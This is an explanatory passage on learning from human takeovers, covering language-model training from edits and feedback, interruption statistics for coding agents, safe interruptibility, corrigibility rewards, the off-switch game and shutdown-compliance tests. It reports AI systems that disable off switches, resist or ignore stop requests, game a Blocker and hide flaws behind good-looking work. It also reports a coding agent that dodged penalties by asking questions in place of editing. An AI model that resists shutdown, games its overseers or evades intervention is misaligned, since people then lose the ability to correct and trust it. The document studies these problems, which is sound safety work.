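A language model writes text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The text so far is its state and the next token is its action. Many models now also work as agents, which run commands and edit files on a user's behalf. Users can step in much as the overseer of the corridor car does:

| What the user does | Closest part of a takeover | What it shows about the better action |
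|---|---|---|
| Rewrites a draft | A takeover with corrective actions | The user's own version |
| Stops an agent mid-task | A takeover alone | Nothing, until the user says or does more |
| Rejects a proposed action and says what to do | A takeover before the mistake | A description, which the agent still has to carry out |
| Accepts a draft or lets the agent run | A left-alone step | At most that the work was tolerable |

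Text has one big advantage over driving because a user who rewrites a draft can go back and correct the mistake itself. When a car makes a mistake at step 7, the overseer can't undo it, so the correction at step 8 starts from a worse position and never shows the right steering for step 7. The draft and the edited version answer the same request, so a learner can compare them directly.

### A teacher that scores every token

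DAgger's closest relative in language-model training is *on-policy distillation*, which has no takeovers. A student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model scores every token. Ordinary distillation instead trains the student on text the teacher wrote, so errors can compound as they do in behavioural cloning. Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 blog post *On-Policy Distillation* names DAgger as an inspiration.

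The student minimises the average, over the tokens it writes, of

log π_student(token | text so far) − log π_teacher(token | text so far)

This is the *reverse* Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the two models on the student's text instead of the teacher's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.06, the penalty for that token is log 10, or about 2.3. The penalty is zero if the teacher also gives it 0.6.

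Thinking Machines Lab used this method on a small model that already scored 60 percent on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. About 150 training steps raised the score to 70 percent. The lab's post also cites results from the developers of the Qwen3 models, who reached 74.4 percent with on-policy distillation and 67.6 percent with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning took ten times as many GPU hours. According to Fu, Huang and colleagues, the method is increasingly common in training models for reasoning and agent work.

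In on-policy distillation, as in DAgger, the learner acts and the teacher judges the states the learner reaches. People label badly when they have no control, but a teacher model doesn't have this problem, and it can score far more than a person could read. *SWE-OPD* (2026) applies the method to software agents with coding histories that can exceed 128,000 tokens. But the teacher scores every token, whether the work is going well or badly, and never decides to step in. The learner therefore can't infer disapproval from when the teacher intervenes, or approval from when it doesn't.

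Unlike DAgger's labels, the scores rate the student's own actions. But they measure how unlikely the teacher was to write a token, not how much harm the token did. In one example from the blog post, a student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher penalises the phrases that began this line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, because it was predictable by then. DAgger has the same problem in the example of the car that drives off the cliff.

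The usual version of the method also ignores how each token affects later scores. Thinking Machines Lab set the discount factor to zero, so each token is credited only with its own score, and found that higher values didn't help. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) contrasts this with a version that scores whole sequences, which amounts to reinforcement learning with the log-probability ratios as rewards. For agents, *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) notes that the teacher scores each step without seeing how the task ends, and proposes having the teacher repair the student's work.

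*ActionOPD* (2026) is closer to the original DAgger. In states the student has reached, a teacher supplies a whole action, such as a command or a message to the user, and the student learns to make that action more likely. Across the models tested, this raised the average score on four benchmarks by 3.3 to 6.9 percentage points over the starting model.

### Learning from edited drafts

A user's choice to edit a text signals disapproval of it, and on-policy distillation has no such signal. In 2024, Gao and colleagues set up two tasks for studying edits, email writing and summarisation. A language model played a user with hidden preferences about style, such as bullet points or a formal greeting, and edited the learner's drafts to fit them. The learner had to work out the preferences from the edits.

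Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, build on these tasks. For a request x, a draft y and an edited version y′, they describe three ways to learn:

demonstration: maximise log π(y′ | x)

preference: maximise log σ(β log [π(y′ | x)/π₀(y′ | x)] − β log [π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)])

cost: minimise the expected amount of editing

Here π₀ is the model that wrote the drafts. The cost is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the draft y into the edited version y′, divided by the length of y. If a user replaces 10 words of a 50-word email, the cost is 0.2. An unedited draft has a cost of 0.

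Copying the edits works well only if users finish the job. Let γ be the smallest chance that a user turns a draft straight into the ideal text. Misra and colleagues prove, under their model of how people edit, that

distance from edited text to ideal ≤ (1 − γ) × distance from drafts to ideal

where the distances are between probability distributions over texts. With γ at 0.9, editing leaves at most a tenth of the original gap. With γ at 0.1, it may leave nine-tenths, and collecting more edits of the same kind won't help a learner that copies them. A preference asks less of the user, since the edited text only has to be better than the draft.

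They tested this with one simulated user who applied every preference and another who applied only some of them each time. The trained models then wrote for the thorough user. The table gives the average editing cost, so lower is better:

| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
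| Copy the edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer the edit to the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choose among the three trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Training models to copy partial edits barely improved their summaries, as the theory predicts. Preference learning worked better with partial edits, but with thorough edits it made summaries worse than no training did. Models trained with a preference loss also often repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers had to trim the output. Combining the two losses produced by far the best summaries, but it barely improved emails when the edits were partial.

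Only the method in the last row learns from the amount of editing. It tries all three trained models and gradually favours the one whose drafts need the least editing. Misra and colleagues did not test a model trained on the amount of editing alone, which would be the nearest equivalent of RLIF, because they found it hard to implement. They also did not test with real users, who may leave a flawed draft alone because fixing it is too much trouble.

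### Learning from the next message

Users can also object in words. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn such objections into a score for every token of the reply. They show the model the user's next message, o, and ask how likely it would have been to write the same reply with that knowledge:

score of a token = log π(token | x, o, reply so far) − log π(token | x, reply so far)

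In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, the model adds an explanation, and the user complains. Given the complaint, the model assigns the explanation's tokens a lower probability, so training discourages them. This is on-policy distillation in which the teacher is the same model with the complaint added to its context. If the user's next message is about something else, the tokens' scores stay close to zero.

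The researchers trained on 14,000 real conversations from a collection chosen for containing feedback. On AlpacaEval, a test of how often a judge prefers a model's answers, a small model's score rose from 37.9 to 46.1 percent and a larger model's from 49.3 to 51.9. The smaller model got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding problems. Training the smaller model to copy the replies in these conversations instead cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9. Older models had written those replies, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations, so copying the replies resembles cloning the steps that led up to a takeover.

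The collection also included about 6,000 conversations that ended after a single reply. The method can't use them because they have no next message. Those users may have been satisfied or given up.

An objection that identifies the faulty step seems to teach a model more than a bare verdict. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a model on its own attempts at problems, using three kinds of feedback. Training with a step-by-step critique beat training with a right-or-wrong reward by 16.11 points and training with a reference solution by 5.27. This suggests that a user who rejects an action and explains why teaches the model more than one who only presses stop, although the critic in this experiment was another model.

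### Training on users of a live product

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company behind the Cursor code editor trains its deployed coding agent on users' reactions. In a cycle of about five hours, the company releases a version of the model, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, checks it on standard tests and releases it again. In A/B tests, which give different users different versions, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 percent more often and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

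Part of the reward for this commercial model came from the edits it made. Because it was never penalised for code it didn't write, it learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky, much as a car can learn to avoid takeovers by staying still. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until the company changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues don't publish the reward formula or say whether pressing stop counts against the model. Unlike RLIF, none of the training studies above uses the moment of an interruption as a reward. Whether that would work for language-model agents is an open question.

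Training on acceptance is better documented for code completion, where a model suggests the next few lines and the user presses Tab to accept them. Cursor trained its completion model on fresh data from users. The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar experiment with an open-source editor, which records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. Not responding therefore counts as disapproval, whereas in Expert Intervention Learning it counts as approval. Designers have to decide how to interpret inaction for each product, because a suggestion takes effect only if the user accepts it, while a running agent continues until someone stops it.

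### What an interruption rate measures

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code, its coding agent. Users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns (a turn is the work it does between two user messages), while more experienced users interrupted it in about 9 percent. Over the same range of experience, the share of sessions in which users let every action run without approval rose from about 20 percent to over 40 percent.

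Experienced users interrupt the agent almost twice as often as beginners, but probably not because it works worse for them. Anthropic suggests that beginners check each action before it runs, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when necessary. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, and the product's default settings steer beginners toward approving each action. If supervision style explains the gap, penalizing each interruption would give the same work almost twice the penalty when an experienced user was supervising.

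Users also interrupt for mixed reasons. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 percent, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 19 percent had little to do with mistakes, because the user already had enough help, wanted to do the next step personally or had changed the requirements. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests web agents on such changes, with users who add to, correct or withdraw parts of their requests.

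Interruption rates can still indicate an agent's quality. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have interrupted less partly because they trusted the agent more. A/B tests like Cursor's are a better guide, because similar groups of users supervise both versions.

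Counting interruptions also misses most objections. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns, and in 45.7 percent they objected after it had finished. The median turn lasted around 20 seconds, so there was often little time to interrupt. Some users never express their disapproval in the conversation. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions for users' complaints and found 16,118 breakdowns. They note that this method misses people who silently discard the output or fix the code themselves.

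Some of these silent rejections can be seen in records of the finished code. In SWE-chat, only 59.4 percent of the code agents wrote survived into the version the user saved. The figure was 65.0 percent when the agent wrote nearly all of the saved code and 55.9 percent when the user also wrote some of it. Yet the agent-written code introduced about three times as many security flaws per line as the jointly written code. Baumann and colleagues say that the survival rate may be higher because the agent's output was better targeted or because users checked it less. The security figures make the second explanation more plausible. If it is right, a reward for code that survives would partly reward code nobody had checked.

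An explicit approval may also be weak evidence that an action is safe. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of requests to run a single action but rejected 39 percent of proposed plans. The company also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session that included one request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent refused it. With that refusal rate, an approval lowers the odds that a command is dangerous by only about 14 percent, even if people approve every safe command. A refusal is stronger evidence. If people refuse 3 percent of safe commands, a refusal multiplies the odds of danger by about 4.5. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users.

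Many agent actions no longer need a user's approval. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have by default used an automated check instead of asking the user about each action. Users' attention is also more divided than it was. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10 percent of people who use Codex, OpenAI's agent, run three or more agents at once at some point each week. If nobody objects to an action by one of those agents, it may be because nobody saw it.

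## Does learning from takeovers make a learner safe?

Calling a learner safe can mean that it does no harm during training, that its finished policy does no harm when nobody is watching, or that it lets people interrupt and correct it. None of these guarantees the others. An alert overseer can keep a car from hitting a wall throughout training, but the car may still hit one after the overseer leaves. A car that drives well may still have learned that takeovers are worth preventing.

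### Blocking catastrophes during training

A learner that works by trial and error normally has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it, which is unacceptable if the mistake is running someone over. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to train programs to play Atari games without a single catastrophe, meaning an action the overseer would not accept even from a beginner. Their method had three stages:

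1. A person watches every frame of a slowed-down game. When the learner is about to do something catastrophic, the person blocks the action, a safe one replaces it, and the learner gets a penalty.
2. A neural network, the Blocker, trains on these decisions until it can predict which actions the person would block.
3. The Blocker replaces the person, the game runs at full speed, and the Blocker keeps watching for good.

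The human stage took about four and a half hours. Without any oversight, the learners caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Dying on the first level | 1 death per 10,000 frames, compared with 50 without oversight |

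Road Runner was harder because the learner could score more points by dying and replaying the first level. That rewarded it for finding any kind of death the Blocker didn't recognise. With an early version of the Blocker, deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames they were almost as common as without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels and retrained it, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

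They also tried penalties without blocking. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the learner could earn in a game, so a catastrophe was never worth it, yet the learner never stopped causing them. In Pong, the reason was *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses old lessons as it trains on new data. A learner that avoids catastrophes stops seeing penalties and gradually forgets them. Even after the learner had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. RLIF, which relies on a similar penalty, should forget less because it keeps old takeovers in memory, whereas the Pong learner trained only on recent play.

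With blocking, the Pong learner still attempted a catastrophe about once in 100 games. The Blocker made the system safe, and the learner would not have been safe without it. Saunders and colleagues also chose catastrophes that a last-moment action could prevent, unlike many car accidents.

Later work has tried to reduce the need for a person. In SAILR, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, a program compares the danger of the learner's proposed action with that of a backup policy's action. If the learner's action is too much more dangerous, the backup policy takes over. Liu et al. (2026) write in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* that the need for constant vigilance still limits the length and scale of training on real robots, and propose a method that needs no person in the loop.

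### Rare dangers after training

Saunders and colleagues give a formula for the human time their method needs:

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, the learner attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples. Collecting them therefore took about 4.4 hours. Once the learner had improved, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would have taken 110 days.

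Takeovers have the same problem. As the learner improves, the overseer steps in less often, so fewer new examples of danger enter the data. Mo and colleagues note that the coverage of the corrections limits any method that imitates them. Emergency stops can narrow the coverage further. In *HiL-ResRL* (2026), a robot-learning method, the operator resets the robot when it gets into a dangerous state that a correction can't fix. Resetting protects the hardware and keeps the policy from learning from hazardous states, but it also gives the robot little practice in them.

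Suppose a door opens into the corridor once in 1,000 runs, and the small car can't cope with it. The car has an 82 percent chance of completing 200 runs without meeting an open door, in which case the overseer would have no reason to intervene. In general, if n independent runs pass without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A thousand clean runs therefore rule out failure rates above about 0.3 percent. If the overseer is sometimes inattentive and catches only half of the failures, a thousand runs without a takeover rule out only rates above about 0.6 percent. Neither figure applies if conditions change after training.

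More runs don't help with dangers the overseer can't recognise. A passenger may be happy with a car that follows the lane perfectly while its brakes overheat. Training can even make this worse, because a learner trained to avoid takeovers is rewarded for driving that looks good to the overseer. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites a similar result for AI systems trained on human ratings. If the raters see only part of what happened, the system can learn to present work that looks good but has hidden flaws.

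SAILR shows what a guarantee for the finished policy would require. If ε is the learner's remaining training error, then without any further intervention

chance of an unsafe event ≤ the backup policy's chance + ε

reward lost ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × chance that the best policy would be overridden + ε

So the learner ends up about as safe as the backup policy, but it may lose reward if the program is too cautious. With γ at 0.99 and a reward of at most 1 per step, no policy can earn more than 100. If the program would override the best policy in 5 percent of runs, the learner may earn up to 10 less than that policy. The proof assumes that the designers know which states are unsafe and that the program's estimates of danger meet certain conditions. There is no such guarantee when the learner relies on a person who reacts late or can't see the danger.

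### Boxes in the rain

Even a skilled policy can go wrong if the learner draws the wrong lesson from being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, which is more important, for a reward of 1. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it gets no reward. The average reward for going outside is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, less than the reward for sorting. The robot learns to stay inside and sort, although nobody meant the shutdowns as criticism of carrying.

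Orseau and Armstrong want interruptions to leave the learner's preferences unchanged. They call a learner *safely interruptible* if, however often people have interrupted it, it comes to act as though nobody would ever do so again. Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour instead of an event in the world. Whether this works depends on how the learner updates its values. Two standard algorithms differ in one term:

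Q-learning: Q(s, a) → r + γ × value of the *best* action in the next state

Sarsa: Q(s, a) → r + γ × value of the action *actually taken* in the next state

If shutting down counts as an action the robot takes outside, with a value of 0, and we ignore the discount, Q-learning values going outside at 1, because the best action there is carrying a box. Sarsa values it at 0.5, because it averages over what actually happened. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not, but that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update uses the action its own policy would have chosen. HIL-SERL's update also uses the policy's own choice, so in principle it doesn't train a robot to rely on being rescued.

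The proof requires the stop button to fail some of the time early on and become fully reliable only in the limit. If every press worked from the start, the robot might never explore enough to learn the reward for carrying. The proof for Q-learning also covers only tasks with a finite number of states, not neural networks. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the definition to several learners that act together.

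### When should a takeover teach?

Safe interruptibility can be compatible with the rest of this field, though the two seem to conflict, because they deal with takeovers that have different causes. Expert Intervention Learning and RLIF depend on takeovers changing what the learner prefers, whereas Orseau and Armstrong want takeovers to leave those preferences unchanged. The overseer of the corridor car took the wheel at step 8 because of how the car was driving, so the car should learn from it. If the overseer had taken the wheel because a fire alarm went off, the car should not conclude that its steering was bad.

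In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) show that the algorithm can't make this distinction by itself. They tested four algorithms on two small grids. In one, a supervisor may stop the learner before it reaches its goal, unless the learner has disabled its off switch. In the other, the learner can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random.

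| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, using its own intended action | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, using the action actually taken | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies, which only compare total rewards | Yes | No |

Designers would want "no" in both columns, but no algorithm achieved that. In both grids, something replaces the actions the learner chooses. An algorithm that ignores the replacements accepts the supervisor but also ignores the effects of whisky, while one that takes them into account avoids both the supervisor and the whisky. Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can get the right behaviour in both cases if they record the effects of whisky as part of the world and the supervisor's actions as external to the task.

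In the warehouse, the best answer is neither to ignore the shutdowns nor to blame them on carrying. Suppose the robot can see whether it is raining before it chooses a job:

| What the robot concludes from shutdowns | What it does | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying is often interrupted | Always sorts | 0.6 |
| Nothing | Always goes outside | 0.5 |
| Carrying is interrupted when it rains | Carries when dry, sorts when wet | 0.8 |

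A robot that learns nothing from shutdowns also needs somebody to fetch it every time it rains. But the third robot is possible only if its data include the weather. Takeover records usually don't include the cause, which, as with coding agents, may have little to do with mistakes. Asking the overseer for a reason would help, even if the only options were "bad driving" and "something else".

### What a penalty encourages

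Q-learning can learn the same values despite interruptions that only replace an action, but not if the interruptions also change the reward. Suppose the warehouse robot uses Q-learning and, as in RLIF, gets a reward of −1 for the step before a takeover. Going outside now brings an average penalty of 0.5, which lowers its value from 1 to 0.5, so the robot stays inside again.

A penalty for takeovers also gives the learner an incentive to avoid them by any means, whether by driving better or by making the overseer less able or less willing to intervene. Influence over the overseer is mostly a theoretical worry for a machine like the corridor car, which can only steer and has few ways to exert it. A software agent that can run commands and write messages has many more. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises formal work on this incentive, which arises whenever human enforcement can keep an agent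 from its goal.

Rewarding the learner for accepting correction causes the opposite problem. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes an agent on a grid that may receive a shutdown request on its way to a target. The agent has a reason to prevent requests if it loses reward for refusing them, and a reason to provoke them if it gains reward for accepting them. Peng and colleagues' reward for the overseer's actions failed for the same reason.

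Hudson's solution is to reward the agent as if it had refused the request, whether or not it did, and add a small bonus δ for accepting. Here is an example with made-up values and δ = 0.1:

| Plan | Value under the original goal | Reward under Hudson's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight to the target, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Prevent requests first, then refuse | 9 | 9 |
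| Prevent requests first, then accept | 9 | 9.1 |

Since the agent can refuse requests without penalty, it gains nothing by working to prevent them. The bonus then makes accepting slightly better than refusing. The agent also has to care only about its immediate reward, or it would still have a reason to protect its goal for the future. In Hudson's grid experiments, agents given standard training resisted shutdown, while agents trained on the new goal accepted it. The scheme doesn't discourage the agent from preventing requests when it can do so without any loss to itself, so the designers have to make sure it never can.

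Complete neutrality may not be ideal either. Some definitions of the shutdown problem require that an agent neither prevent nor cause shutdown requests. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement not to cause them, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to stop it. Robot-gated methods such as ThriftyDAgger already encourage interruption in a small way, by asking for help.

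### Takeovers as information

A learner might instead accept a takeover because the overseer probably knows something it doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a robot that is considering an action worth U to a person. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure what U is. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce its plan and wait for the person to let it go ahead or switch it off.

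A rational person allows the action only if U, its value to them, is positive. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 75 percent chance that U is 4 and a 25 percent chance that it is −8. Acting at once is worth 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 8 = 1 on average. Letting the person decide is worth 0.75 × 4 = 3 on average, because the person will stop the action if it is harmful. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working.

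If the person sometimes makes the wrong choice, with probability e, waiting is worth 3(1 − e) − 2e = 3 − 5e. That is better than acting as long as e is below 0.4. The more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes it will put up with:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Robot waits if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 | 3 − 5e | 40% of the time |
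| 95% | 3.4 | 3.8 − 4.2e | 9.5% of the time |
| 100% | 4 | 4 − 4e | Never strictly better |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what to do and the toddler is a poor judge, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also contrast a person with lightning, which can shut a robot down too but strikes whether the robot's action is good or bad. The robot learns nothing from a strike, so it gains nothing by leaving itself exposed. Similarly, a learner that treats takeovers only as penalties has little reason to leave itself open to them.

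Whether the robot waits depends on several conditions. It has to be trying to do what is best for the person, which is hard to arrange, and it has to be uncertain about what that is. The person's good choices have to outweigh their mistakes. Asking has to carry no penalty, a condition that Garber and colleagues attribute to Freedman and Gleave. The off switch also has to be the robot's only source of information about U, because otherwise the robot might do better to learn about U elsewhere and decide for itself.

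These conditions are a problem for a robot that learns from takeovers. With each takeover, the robot learns more about what the person wants, so it becomes less uncertain and has less reason to defer. This does no harm if the overseer is perfectly rational, since waiting is then never worse than acting. But real overseers make mistakes, and a robot that has learned a great deal may conclude that it knows better. It may be wrong, for example because it learned from poor corrections. Designers can't simply keep the robot very uncertain, because that would make it less useful. *The Oversight Game* (2025) mentions a proposal by Nayebi that ranks the agent's goals in a strict order of priority instead of relying on uncertainty.

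Deference can also fail when the person and the machine know different things. Garber and colleagues imagine an assistant that has code for deleting files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. Each of the four combinations is equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
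|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should say yes only on version 2, for an average value of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs version 1 code without asking and asks only about version 2 code, which gives (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even an assistant that fully shares the goals of a perfectly rational person may do better by sometimes not asking. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the person knows everything the machine knows. A safety driver watching a simple car on an open road may come close to knowing that much, but somebody supervising three coding agents at once does not.

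### Do current agents stop when told to?

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into records of AI agents' work and gave the agents a way to check whether the requests were genuine. In 63,000 tests of seven models, the agents failed to comply in 0.8 percent of cases on one set of coding tasks, 3.6 percent on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4 percent on real sessions from SWE-chat. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed in no more than 0.3 percent of cases on any of the three, while Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model, failed in 11.7 percent on the command-line tasks. When agents carried on, they often cited the unfinished task or doubted that the request was genuine.

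When the researchers removed the check, Fable 5's rate on the command-line tasks rose from 0 to 23 percent. Some of that increase may be reasonable caution, since outsiders can easily disrupt an agent that obeys every message telling it to stop. In a smaller test, the models that complied most readily also tended to obey fake requests.

Biyani and colleagues measured only what agents do after they receive a request, so an agent that kept its operator from making one would count as fully compliant. They also didn't train any models on takeovers, so their results don't show whether penalising takeovers makes an agent more likely to resist them.
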